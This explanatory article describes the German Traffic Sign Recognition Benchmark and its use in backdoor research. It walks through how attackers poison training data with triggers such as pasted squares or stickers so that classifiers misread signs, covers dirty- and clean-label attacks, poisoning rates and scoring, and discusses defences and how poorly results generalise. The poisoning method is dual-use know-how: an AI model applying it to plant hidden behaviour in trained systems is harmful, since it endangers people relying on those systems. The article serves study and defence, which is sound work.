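# The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark in backdoor research, and how far its results carry to real road signs

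## What is the German sign benchmark, and what is a backdoor attack?

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) is a public set of about 52,000 small photographs, each cropped around one German road sign. Researchers at the Institut für Neuroinformatik (INI), part of Ruhr-Universität Bochum, built it with a colleague in Copenhagen for a 2011 competition in which teams wrote programs to name the sign in each picture. Researchers have since also used it to study backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a neural network (a program that learns a task from examples) during training. A network with a backdoor reads ordinary signs correctly, but when a sign carries a mark the attacker chose, it gives the answer the attacker picked. GTSRB's pictures come from real roads, and backdoor papers often present it as their realistic test.

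### Making the pictures

The Bochum group made the dataset from about ten hours of video, recorded from a car on various types of German road. They filmed only in daytime, in March, October and November 2010. *Man vs. Computer*, the 2012 journal article on the dataset by Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, describes a Prosilica GC 1380CH camera with automatic exposure that took 25 frames a second, each 1360 by 1024 pixels. Annotators labelled the signs in the full frames, and the group then cut out each sign as a separate image. Each image keeps a border around the sign that is 10 percent of the sign's size and at least 5 pixels wide, to help programs that look for edges.

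A camera in a moving car films the same sign many times, and the group called each resulting series of pictures a track. Tracks ran from about 5 to about 250 pictures, depending on the car's speed. Pictures from a slow approach were nearly identical, and keeping them all would have filled the set with near-copies of signs that drivers pass slowly, such as stop signs and low speed limits. So the group discarded every track with fewer than 30 pictures, then every class of sign with fewer than nine tracks, and took 30 evenly spaced pictures from each remaining track. This reduced the set from 144,769 pictures of 2,416 signs in 70 classes to 51,840 pictures in 43 classes. Within a track, the sign starts out small and low-resolution and ends up large, often with motion blur, and the light and background may change.

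INI states on its dataset page that each real sign occurs only once, meaning that it contributes a single track. The group also kept tracks whole when dividing the data, so all 30 pictures of a sign went either to the training set, from which a program learns, or to the test set, on which researchers score it. Otherwise, a program could do well on the test because it had already seen the same sign, with the same scratches and the same tree behind it.

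The usual division has 39,209 training pictures and 12,630 test pictures. *Evaluating the Reliability of CNN Models on Classifying Traffic and Road Signs* (2023) gives the same total, 51,839, which is one fewer than the 51,840 in the dataset's own paper. The missing picture is from the training set. Each track should have 30 pictures of one sign, and the test pictures make exactly 421 tracks, while the training pictures are one short of 1,307 tracks. The missing picture makes no practical difference. There are 1,728 tracks in total, so the roughly 52,000 pictures show only about that many different signs.

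Published image sizes also differ. INI's page gives a range of 15x15 to 250x250 pixels, whereas Lopes da Silva and Fernandes (2022), in *Bridging the Gap between Real and Synthetic Traffic Sign Repositories*, list files from 25x25 to 232x266. The border around each sign probably explains most of the difference. A sign 15 pixels wide with a 5-pixel border on each side fills a file 25 pixels wide, and the largest sign Stallkamp and colleagues report, 222x193 pixels, comes to roughly 266x232 with its border. INI's upper figure of 250 looks rounded.

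The 43 classes vary widely in size. *Traffic sign classification using CNN and detection using faster-RCNN and YOLOV4* reports 210 training pictures for the 20 km/h speed limit and 2,250 for the 50 km/h limit. Each track has 30 pictures of one physical sign, so a network learns the 20 km/h class from seven signs and the 50 km/h class from 75. Speed limits make up about a third of the set. The rest are other prohibitions, signs that end a restriction, blue mandatory signs, triangular danger signs, and a few with a unique shape, such as the stop sign.

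### The 2011 competition

Entrants received the cropped pictures, each containing exactly one sign, and had to return a text file with one line per picture, giving the file name and a class number from 0 to 42. The score was the share of correct lines. All mistakes counted equally, so reading a 30 km/h limit as 120 lowered the score as much as reading it as 20. INI later ran a separate competition for finding signs in street scenes, the German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark (GTSDB).

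INI released the first training pictures on 1 December 2010 and opened an online round on 19 January 2011, which gave teams three days to submit. More than 20 teams took part. Some uploaded so many variants of their programs that they were in effect tuning them to the test pictures, and INI imposed a limit of ten submissions. The best entry, from the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, reached 98.98%. Sermanet and LeCun (2011), in *Traffic sign recognition with multi-scale convolutional networks*, came second with 98.97% and put the human score at 98.81%. (The results table in Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, the organisers' 2011 paper, prints 99.81 for the humans but ranks them below both teams, which must be a misprint.)

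Teams could have cheated in the online test by labelling the pictures by hand. The organisers therefore held a final on 2 August 2011 at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks in San Jose, California, using pictures that nobody else had seen. Each team had about 80 minutes to run its program and could submit once.

| Entrant in the final | Correct | Mistakes in 12,630 pictures (approx.) |
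|---|---|---|
| IDSIA, committee of convolutional networks | 99.46% | 68 |
| Best single person | 99.22% | 99 |
| Average of 32 people | 98.84% | 147 |
| Sermanet, multi-scale convolutional network | 98.31% | 213 |
| CAOR, random forests | 96.14% | 488 |
| Organisers' baseline, linear discriminant analysis | 95.68% | 546 |

A convolutional network learns small visual filters directly from the pixels, whereas older methods relied on features designed by people. IDSIA's committee combined the outputs of several such networks. Ciresan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) wrote in *Multi-Column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* that their method beat humans on the benchmark "by a factor of two". It made 68 mistakes, compared with 147 for the average person, but the ratio is closer to 1.5 against the best person. The comparison was also a little unfair to people. The 32 volunteers each sorted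 400 pictures by clicking on buttons, and many of the pictures were dark, tiny or blurred in ways that a driver never has to deal with. The organisers picked the best person from eight candidates in a trial on 500 pictures, and that person then sorted the whole test set over several sessions. More than 70% of that person's mistakes were on speed limit signs, mostly at resolutions where the digits run together.

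Over 15% of IDSIA's mistakes came from one physical sign, a diamond-shaped priority sign whose yellow centre was washed out in about half of its 30 pictures. The test set has only 421 signs, so a single badly lit one can change a score in the second decimal place.

Eight months after INI released the first pictures, the task was nearly solved. Even linear discriminant analysis, a simple method that needs little computation, got 19 pictures in 20 right. A later network tops the final leaderboard, INI's *GTSRB results*, with 99.71%, and INI stopped taking submissions in 2019. In *Synset Signset Germany*, Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) trained a modern network that scored 99.9%, and they described a "saturation of possible improvements" on the benchmark. This saturation is useful for studying backdoors because a classifier (a model that names the sign in a cropped picture) almost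 never errs on ordinary pictures, so a sudden run of wrong answers must come from the attack.

### Planting a backdoor

Suppose an attacker wants a sign classifier to read a 30 km/h sign as a 120 km/h sign whenever it has a small yellow square on it. The yellow square is called the trigger, and "120 km/h" is the target class. The attacker cannot change the finished classifier but can add pictures to its training set, perhaps because the developer collects data from outside sources.

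The attacker copies some training pictures of 30 km/h signs, pastes a yellow square onto each copy, changes the labels from "30" to "120", and adds the copies to the training set. The developer then trains the network as usual, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Thousands of clean pictures teach it that the digits 30 go with the label "30". The altered pictures have the same digits but a different label, and only the square sets them apart as a group. The easiest way for the network to fit both is to learn the digits plus a rule that a yellow square means 120. Once trained, it classifies a clean 30 km/h sign as 30 and the same sign with a square as 120. The developer doesn't notice the problem because the test pictures are clean.

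This is very close to a real experiment. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) includes a GTSRB attack with a yellow square, meant to look like a sticker, as the trigger and the 120 km/h limit as the target class. The attack altered 30 pictures from each of several classes, including stop signs and yield signs. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many variations on this scheme. Triggers can be faint patterns spread over the whole picture or slight warps of its shape, and some attackers leave the training data alone and edit the numbers inside a finished model before passing it on. On GTSRB, though, poisoned training pictures are the basic case.

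The poisoning rate is the share of training pictures that the attacker has altered:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{altered training pictures}}{\text{all training pictures}}$$

A poisoning rate of 1% means 392 pictures in the full GTSRB training set, but the number depends on which training set a paper used. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) uses a GTSRB training set of 26,640 pictures, about the size of the portion that INI published for the online round, so 1% is 266 pictures.

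The example is a dirty-label attack because the attacker changed the labels. Anyone who looks through the training data may notice a picture that plainly shows a 30 but is labelled "120". A clean-label attack avoids this mismatch. The attacker adds the yellow square only to pictures that really show 120 km/h signs and leaves the labels alone, so every label is true. This is harder because the content of each altered example already fits its label. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) gives this reason for text models, and it also applies to pictures. A network that can recognise "120" from the digits can classify the picture without the square, so it may learn next to nothing about the square.

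Attackers get round this by distorting the digits. In the clean-label attack that the 2021 clustering paper tests, they heavily distort each picture, then add several patches, so the patches become the most reliable clue to the label. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) traces the idea to work by Turner and colleagues in 2019, and states that clean-label attacks generally need a higher poisoning rate and still succeed less often. *Narcissus* (2022), however, describes a clean-label attack that alters just 0.05% of the training set, which would be about 20 pictures in GTSRB.

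A clean-label attacker can alter only pictures of the target class, so the size of that class limits the poisoning rate. Because the classes are uneven, the maximum rate is 0.54% for the 20 km/h sign, which has 210 pictures, and 5.7% for the 50 km/h sign. Dirty-label attackers can alter pictures from any class, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses the yellow square first and relies on training to give it its effect, so the same square should have little effect on a network that never saw the altered pictures. Evasion attacks, also called adversarial examples, leave the model unchanged, and the attacker searches for a change to the picture that fools it.

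### Scoring an attack

An attacker has two goals, and researchers report a number for each. Clean accuracy is the share of test pictures without the trigger that the network gets right. The attacker wants it to stay close to that of an untampered network, because a developer who saw it fall from 99% to 90% would look for the cause.

The other number is the attack success rate. Researchers take the test pictures, add the trigger to each, and count how often the network gives the target class. They should leave out the pictures that already belong to the target class, since a network that reads a real 120 km/h sign as 120 has only done its job. Write $f(x)$ for the network's answer to a picture $x$, $y$ for the true label, $t$ for the target class and $T(x)$ for the picture with the trigger added. Then

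$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{number of test pictures with } y \neq t \text{ and } f(T(x)) = t}{\text{number of test pictures with } y \neq t}$$

For example, a test set might have 100 pictures, ten of which show a 120 km/h limit. If the researcher pastes the yellow square onto the other 90 and the network classifies 81 of them as 120 km/h signs, the attack success rate is 81/90, or 90%. If the attack is meant to work only on 30 km/h signs, the researcher counts only those signs.

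Some definitions omit the exclusion. The formula in the survey by Abbasi and colleagues covers the whole test set, so in the small example it would give the attacker a 10% success rate against a perfect network with no backdoor. The distortion is smaller on GTSRB because no class makes up 10% of the test set. With the 50 km/h limit as the target, a clean network would score about 5.7% by this formula, and a true rate of 90% would come out as 90.6%. The difference can therefore matter when an attack barely works, or when researchers claim that a defence has cut the rate to almost nothing, but it hardly matters for the high rates that attack papers tend to report.

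In most GTSRB experiments, the $T$ in the formula is a stamped trigger: a few lines of software write the yellow square into the pixels of a stored file, in the same place and the same shade every time. A physical trigger is a real object, such as a yellow sticker on a real 30 km/h sign, which the camera photographs along with the sign at varying distances and in varying light. Software cannot add a real object to the 12,630 existing photographs, so testing a physical trigger requires putting the sticker on a sign and taking new ones.

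## Why did backdoor researchers settle on this dataset?

The standard example of a backdoor attack uses an American road sign. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign and showed that a tampered network classified it as a speed limit sign. They did not use GTSRB. Other researchers began using it about two years later to test defences against the same attack, and later papers continued to use it.

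### The stop sign and the Post-it note

Gu and colleagues were concerned about outsourced training. Training a large network could take weeks on many processors, so people paid a cloud company to do it or downloaded a network that someone else had trained. The supplier could plant a backdoor, and a customer who checked the network only on ordinary pictures would accept it. They first tried this on MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of handwritten digits. A bright mark in the corner made the network mislabel more than 99% of the marked digits in the way the attacker wanted. They conceded that a backdoored digit reader is "hardly a serious threat" and moved on to road signs, which they introduced as "a more realistic scenario".

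The road-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues was closer to a car's task than much of the work that followed. They used 8,612 pictures of American signs, each with boxes marking the signs. Their network was a detector, which first finds the signs in a whole frame and then classifies each one, in this case as a stop, speed limit or warning sign. To poison a training picture, they used the box to locate the sign and pasted a small image near the bottom of it, scaled to the sign so that it always looked about as big as a Post-it note. They could not tilt the image to match the sign because the dataset did not record angles. The images they tried were a yellow square, a bomb and a flower.

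With the yellow square, the tampered detector misclassified 90.3% of stop signs as speed limits. The rate was 94.2% with the bomb and 93.7% with the flower. Average accuracy on clean pictures stayed close to the untampered detector's 90.0%, and the lowest of the three tampered detectors scored 87.1%. As a control, Gu and colleagues also ran the untampered detector on signs with the yellow square, and its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. So the square lowers accuracy even without a backdoor, and part of a backdoor's apparent effect on a detector may just come from the mark interfering with recognition.

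In all of these tests, software had pasted the trigger into the images. Gu and colleagues then put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored detector labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. People tend to retell this part of the paper. It shows that a backdoor learned from pasted squares can respond to a real paper note, but one photograph of one sign can't establish a success rate.

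### From American streets to German crops

The German pictures were not used in one of the first defence papers either. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), co-written by two of the BadNets researchers, describes a defence that removes the parts of a network that stay inactive on clean pictures, since a backdoor may be using them. For road signs, it used the same American dataset as BadNets, with 6,889 training and 1,724 test pictures, and the same kind of detector.

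The switch came with Neural Cleanse, a 2019 defence that became one of the usual ones to test new attacks against. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that would make the network assign every picture to that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, a backdoor probably leads to it. The Neural Cleanse paper re-created the BadNets attack on four tasks to test the defence, using GTSRB for road signs. On GTSRB, the attack succeeded on 97.4% of pictures, the network still classified 96.5% of clean pictures correctly, and Neural Cleanse flagged the right class.

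With GTSRB, the network no longer had to find the sign, because the pictures are already cropped. The trigger became a 4-by-4-pixel white square in the bottom right corner of a 32-pixel-wide picture, where it would not cover anything important. On a round sign, that corner lies outside the sign, so the square covers background such as sky or trees, where a Post-it note could not be stuck. Researchers kept the BadNets method of poisoning training data and still treated the test as one about road signs, but they dropped the detector and the note on the sign's face.

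Other groups also chose GTSRB. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019), Li, Xue and colleagues tested their attacks on MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures of ten kinds of object. From GTSRB they picked stop signs, speed limits and warning signs, the same three categories the BadNets detector used. *Universal Litmus Patterns Revealing Backdoor Attacks in CNNs* (2020) presents a quick test for backdoored networks and evaluates it on thousands of networks trained on GTSRB, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of a large photo collection. On GTSRB, the test would score a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one about 96% of the time.

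By 2020 researchers could justify using GTSRB by pointing to earlier papers that had used it. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) trained a second network to draw a different trigger for every picture, so that a trigger made for one picture doesn't work on another. This defeats Neural Cleanse, which looks for a single patch that works on every picture. They tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, "following the previous backdoor papers", because many earlier attacks and defences had used all three, which made results easier to compare. On GTSRB the attack succeeded 99.84% of the time, and clean accuracy was 99.27%. *LIRA* (2021), which describes an attack with hard-to-see triggers, also justifies the same three datasets by their wide use.

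In 2022, *BackdoorBench*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, built the dataset into a toolkit with common code for eight attacks and nine defences. It tested every attack against every defence, and with no defence, on four "commonly used datasets": CIFAR-10, GTSRB, Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. With five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10% and five kinds of network, this came to 8,000 evaluations. Anyone who downloads the toolkit gets GTSRB ready to use, along with a table of earlier results to beat.

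### How standard is it?

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) give the best count of the datasets backdoor researchers use. In *SoK*, they reviewed 183 papers on defences, nearly all of which appeared between 2018 and 2025 at nine leading security and AI conferences. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Most papers used three datasets, and few used more than six.

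In their conclusion, Abad and colleagues write that 73% of defences were tested *only* on MNIST or CIFAR-10. That can't be right if most papers used three datasets, so the weaker wording in their introduction must be the accurate one. Most papers would then have used at least one other dataset, such as GTSRB. Abad and colleagues state no share for GTSRB in their text, so the evidence that it is standard has to come from researchers who describe it that way, which they do fairly consistently. CIFAR-10 is clearly the default in this field, and GTSRB is more of a customary addition.

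Small citation slips also suggest how routine the choice has become. Stallkamp and colleagues wrote the papers on GTSRB, while Houben and colleagues wrote the later one on GTSDB, a separate benchmark of whole street scenes. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu and colleagues almost certainly cite the GTSDB paper for GTSRB's cropped pictures, because the reference number falls between those for He and Howard in an alphabetical list, where Houben would appear but Stallkamp would not. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) seem to make the same mistake in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*. Li and colleagues give GTSRB two different reference numbers in consecutive sentences.

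Nguyen and Tran's main table lists 39,252 training pictures, but their supplement gives the correct 39,209. The extra 43 are probably annotation files, since the GTSRB download has 43 class folders with one such file in each. The miscount doesn't change any result, but it suggests that people now take GTSRB from earlier papers and code without going back to the Bochum group's descriptions of how they made it.

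### Testing the reasons

One obvious reason is that training on GTSRB takes little computing power. It has fewer than 40,000 training pictures, which researchers usually shrink to 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet-1K has over 25 times as many pictures, and networks normally take them at 224 by 224 pixels, which is 49 times the area, so one pass through its training data involves well over a thousand times as many pixels. The difference matters because a backdoor paper may need hundreds of trained networks, one for each combination of attack, defence and poisoning rate. Li and colleagues ran all their experiments on one computer with a GTX 1080, a graphics card sold for gaming. But this doesn't explain why researchers use GTSRB in particular, since CIFAR-10 and MNIST also take little computing power.

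The mix of classes is a better reason for choosing GTSRB in particular. Alex and colleagues paired it with CIFAR-10 because CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, while GTSRB has 43 unequal ones and images of varying size. The unequal classes matter to an attacker because they limit how many images a clean-label attack can alter. The number of classes also suits a method like Neural Cleanse, which looks for one class that stands out from the rest. An outlier is easier to identify among 43 classes than among ten, and 43 searches do not take long. The varying image sizes matter less because most papers resize all the images first.

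GTSRB doesn't add difficulty, however. Wu and colleagues measured how well five kinds of network did on each of their datasets before any attack:

| Dataset | Classes | Training pictures | Best of five networks | Worst of five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 43 | 39,209 | 98.46% | 87.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 93.90% | 64.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 70.51% | 48.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 57.28% | 38.78% |

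GTSRB was the easiest of the four datasets for all five networks. Wu and colleagues left out the usual techniques for raising accuracy, so the figures are lower than they could be. The high accuracy gives GTSRB an advantage over the American signs used in 2017, where even the detector without a backdoor got one picture in ten wrong, but adding GTSRB to CIFAR-10 does not give researchers a harder test.

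Researchers probably first chose GTSRB mainly because its safety risk is easy to understand. Anyone can picture the danger of a misread stop sign, while nobody is hurt when a network mistakes a small picture of a frog for a ship. Li and colleagues wrote that GTSRB, unlike MNIST and CIFAR, has "a direct real-world scenario application". Cars do read signs, but the attack Li and colleagues ran on the dataset has a much less direct application. Their trigger was the word "Apple" repeated 100 times, converted to binary and hidden in the lowest bits of the picture's colour values. The message has 4,000 bits and a 32 by 32 colour picture has 3,072 values, so some values carry two bits, and no value can change by more than 3 on a scale of 0 to 255. Nobody could put this on a metal sign, and it would be lost in ordinary camera noise, so an attacker would have to alter the picture after the camera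 had taken it.

Alex and colleagues, who studied what happens when several attackers poison the same training set, also linked GTSRB to realism. They tuned every defence on CIFAR-10 and then ran it unchanged on GTSRB, to judge how it would perform "in realistic settings". This is sensible, because a real defender usually can't tune a defence against attacks they know about. The realism comes from the lack of tuning, so any second dataset would have worked, but a reader who sees "GTSRB" and "realistic" close together could easily assume it has to do with roads.

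### What a shared test is good for

Researchers most often say they use the dataset so that results can be compared, which is a good reason. If every group tested its attack on its own pictures, nobody could tell whether a new attack beat an old one or just had easier pictures. Wu and colleagues built their toolkit because they thought the field had this problem. New methods came out quickly, but their inventors compared them with only a few earlier ones and used different settings, so the number of papers did not measure progress. Abad and colleagues criticise the narrow choice of datasets but accept that the dominance of CIFAR-10 makes studies easier to compare, and they want the field to maintain a public list of baseline results.

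A shared dataset makes results only partly comparable. The Neural Cleanse tests used 35,288 GTSRB training pictures, 90% of the full set, presumably because the developers held back the rest for checking. The clustering defence of 2021 used 26,640. Papers also differ in the network, the target class and the poisoning rate, so two success rates on GTSRB can come from quite different experiments. Only a common protocol like the one in *BackdoorBench* removes these differences.

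The larger drawback is that a result on a small dataset may hold only for that dataset. Abad and colleagues tested this by rerunning 15 published defences against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. Their 2,798 completed runs took more than 170 days of computing. They kept each defence at its authors' default settings and varied the kind of network and the poisoning rate.

Some defences that did well on the small datasets failed on ImageNet-1K. PDB kept about 99% clean accuracy on MNIST while holding the attack success rate below 10%, but it failed completely on ImageNet-1K. NAD was the best overall on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet-1K it left networks with a clean accuracy of 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Only Metasift stopped the attacks on ImageNet-1K and left a usable network, with an attack success rate of 1% or less and a clean accuracy of roughly 66%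 to 80%.

Abad and colleagues also measured how much each defence's result depended on the dataset. For every setting, they calculated how far the attack success rates on the three datasets lay, on average, from their mean. Rates of 10%, 50% and 90% would give about 27 points, and identical rates would give zero. Three defences, including PDB, came close to zero. The other two had reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K to nearly nothing, so their low scores aren't evidence of reliability, because a network that can't recognise anything also fails to recognise the trigger.

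Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably made some of the defences look worse than they are. Attack success rates also varied with the dataset. With no defence in place, the clean-label attack Narcissus succeeded between 47% and 84% of the time on CIFAR-100, but under 2% of the time on ImageNet-1K, where a single class is too small a share of the data for the attack to poison enough images.

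Abad and colleagues did not rerun anything on GTSRB, so their results don't show directly how far GTSRB results generalise. ImageNet-1K is also an odd substitute for road signs, since a car needs to tell apart far fewer than 1,000 things. The experiments by Alex and colleagues are more relevant because they include GTSRB. When several attacks were present at once, Spectral Signatures, which looks for poisoned pictures by their unusual traces inside the network, was the best existing defence on CIFAR-10 but failed on GTSRB. On average, the existing defences let through 64% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 84% on GTSRB.

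An attack that changes a single pixel failed on GTSRB when used alone, but succeeded more than 90% of the time when other attackers had poisoned the same data. Success rates can therefore change a great deal with the set-up, both between two sets of small pictures and within one of them. It seems unwise to expect a GTSRB figure to hold for a camera on a road, where the conditions differ much more.

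### Why no physical dataset took its place

Researchers who wanted to test real stickers or objects as triggers had almost no public data. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, identified this shortage as the main obstacle to work on physical triggers. Training a backdoor with a physical trigger requires many photographs of ordinary things with the trigger object next to them, and many without it. An earlier project on face recognition took more than 3,000 photographs of people for this purpose.

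Wenger and colleagues proposed a way to avoid this work. Large public photo collections already contain many pictures with two objects in them, so a researcher could choose one object as the trigger and relabel the pictures in which it appears. If every picture of a table with a pencil on it gets the label "chair", then a pencil becomes a trigger. To find good triggers, they treated the collection as a network in which each kind of object is a point and a line joins two kinds that appear together, weighted by how many pictures they share. An object with many heavy lines is a promising trigger because it often appears alongside many other things.

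They then chose to attack classes that appear alongside the trigger but seldom with one another, so that the network would not confuse one class with another's trigger. In the Open Images collection, for example, this method identified jeans as a possible trigger for classes including guitars and motorcycles. Models trained on such data behaved much like those trained on photographs that researchers had staged, so the method does work for everyday objects.

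Searching an existing dataset for objects that can serve as triggers doesn't work for GTSRB. The method needs pictures with at least two labelled objects, and each GTSRB picture has one label, for the sign the Bochum group cropped it around. The border of a few pixels leaves hardly any room for a second object, and nobody has marked which signs carry a sticker. Researchers would therefore have to stage photographs sign by sign, for every class. This is harder than with faces, where volunteers can come to a laboratory and put on sunglasses, because road signs stand beside public roads and drivers rely on them.

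## What does a typical experiment on it measure?

Most backdoor papers that use GTSRB report much the same experiment, run entirely in software on photographs that the Bochum group took in 2010.

### One run, step by step

The BackdoorBench toolkit fixes every setting, and Wu, Chen and colleagues list them in the toolkit's supplementary material. The simplest attack, which the field calls BadNets after the 2017 paper, goes like this on GTSRB:

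1. They resize every picture to 32 by 32 pixels, whatever its original size.
2. They choose training pictures at random from the whole set, at a poisoning rate between 0.1% and 10%.
3. In each chosen picture, they turn a 3-by-3 square of pixels in the bottom right corner pure white, with no gap between the square and the edges.
4. They relabel all of these pictures as class 0, the 20 km/h limit, whatever sign they really show.
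5. They train a PreAct-ResNet18 for 50 passes through the data, 128 pictures at a time. This is a variant of ResNet-18, a common convolutional network with 18 layers.
6. They run the finished network on the test pictures as they are, which gives the clean accuracy, and again with the white square added, which gives the attack success rate.

At a 5% poisoning rate, about six pictures in a group of 128 contain the square. The square is exactly 3 by 3 pixels in every resized picture, so the software must add it after resizing.

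Every run in the toolkit starts from the same random seed, so each published score reflects only one seed. When Wu and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 runs with five seeds, most results barely changed. But in the 2024 version of their paper, they write that attack scores often vary a lot between repetitions, because each one poisons a different random set of pictures. A gap of a point or two between attacks in different papers therefore probably means little.

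Other researchers change individual steps. *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (2022) keeps the pictures at 128 by 128 pixels and uses a coloured 6-by-6 square. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) cuts off the border around each sign before resizing and uses a white triangle in the bottom left corner. *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense* (2022) uses the smaller training set of 26,640 pictures.

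Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, poisoned a fixed 70 pictures from each class they attacked, using a patch whose colour and position changed from one attack to the next. When they attacked all 42 classes other than the target, they poisoned 2,940 pictures, or about 7.5% of the training set. In a class with only 210 pictures, 70 is a third of the class's training data.

### Typical scores

*BATT* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) closely follows the usual protocol, with 32-by-32-pixel pictures, a ResNet-18 and 5% poisoning. Its own attack uses a 16-degree rotation of the whole picture as the trigger, and it uses the white patch as a baseline. The table compares this baseline with similar patches in other papers.

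| Experiment | Picture size | Stamp | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 32x32 | white patch | 97.39% | 94.79% |
| Wu and colleagues | 32x32 | 3x3 white square | 97.56% | 94.84% |
| *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* | 128x128 | 6x6 coloured square | 98.07% | 100% |
| Qiu and colleagues, four networks | 32x32, no border | white triangle, 3.5% of the picture | 98.47–98.95% | 99.35–99.87% |

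*Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* used a poisoning rate of 10%, and Wu and colleagues almost certainly did too. Their GTSRB table omits the rate, but the matching CIFAR-10 table agrees to the second decimal with a run they label as 10%.

Clean accuracy hardly changes. An untampered network scored 97.51% for Xu and colleagues, and the backdoored one gave about 15 fewer correct answers out of 12,630. The attack success rate varies more with the type of trigger. Under the same settings, the 16-degree rotation succeeded 99.97% of the time, a faint image blended over the whole picture 85.4%, and WaNet, which warps the picture slightly, 67.7%. To make the network respond to the 16-degree angle and not to rotation in general, Xu and colleagues also turned all the other training pictures by random angles of up to 10 degrees.

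Xu and colleagues seem to have included test pictures that already belonged to the target class when they calculated the attack success rate. Their untampered networks have a rate of 9.98% on CIFAR-10, where each class is a tenth of the test set, and 5.75% on GTSRB, where the target was the 30 km/h limit. Without the pictures already in the target class, the 94.79% in the table would be about 94.5%.

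Even a tiny stamp works at these poisoning rates. Wu and colleagues varied the width of the white square on GTSRB and got these success rates:

| Width of the square | PreAct-ResNet18 | VGG-19 (a plainer network) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 92.25% | 89.01% |
| 2 pixels | 93.99% | 93.50% |
| 3 pixels | 94.84% | 94.52% |
| 4 pixels | 96.83% | 96.38% |
| 5 pixels | 97.49% | 96.40% |

Alex and colleagues, by contrast, found that a one-pixel attack failed on GTSRB when it was the only attack. The most likely reason for the disagreement is the poisoning rate, which strongly affects how often small patches succeed. In Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, the 3-by-3 square succeeded 1.2% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 50% at 0.5%, 75% at 1%, 89% at 5% and 95% at 10%. A reported success rate above 90% for a small patch is therefore partly due to heavy poisoning.

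At a given poisoning rate, small patches may work somewhat less well on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues saw this at 5% and attributed it to GTSRB being "more complex", which is odd because GTSRB is the easiest of their four datasets for networks to classify. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) reports the same pattern for a different patch attack and attributes it to GTSRB's larger number of classes. That attack used 0.5% of the GTSRB training set, or 196 pictures, while a blended attack in the same paper needed only 0.3%, or 118.

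### Failures that the scores hide

Wu and colleagues also report the robust accuracy, the share of stamped pictures that the network still classifies correctly. For the 3-by-3 square on GTSRB, it was 5.10%. The attack's success rate was 94.84%, and the two add up to 99.94%, so when the attack failed, the network nearly always classified the sign correctly.

Those failures amount to about 640 test pictures. The test set has 30 pictures of each sign, so the failures could all come from as few as 22 signs. One plausible cause is a bright sky in the bottom right corner, where a white square would change almost nothing, but this is a guess based on the trigger's design.

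The attack success rate means little without the clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues ran a defence called ABL, which picks out suspicious training pictures and makes the network unlearn them. Some settings ruined the network, leaving it with a clean accuracy of 0.48% and an attack success rate of 100%. A network that labelled every picture a 20 km/h sign would get the same scores, because that class makes up 0.48% of the test set. Such a network has no backdoor in any useful sense, even though its attack success rate is perfect.

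Clean accuracy is also a weak check on the target class, because 20 km/h signs make up only 0.48% of the test pictures, or 60 pictures of two physical signs. If poisoning ruined the network's ability to read real 20 km/h signs, clean accuracy would fall by less than half a percentage point, and a reader would probably take the drop for noise. Such damage is a reasonable concern, since the attack adds so many false examples to that class.

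Many papers then apply a defence and measure again. To put the outcome in one number, Wu and colleagues use the defence effectiveness rate:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{CA}}) + 1}{2}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ is the fall in the attack success rate and $\Delta_{\text{CA}}$ is the fall in clean accuracy. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores close to 1. Xu and colleagues applied NAD, which retrains the network on a few clean pictures, to their white-patch network. The attack success rate fell from 94.79% to 0.21% and clean accuracy from 97.39% to 95.77%, which gives a DER of 0.96. NAD lowered neither number against the rotation trigger, so the DER is 0.5.

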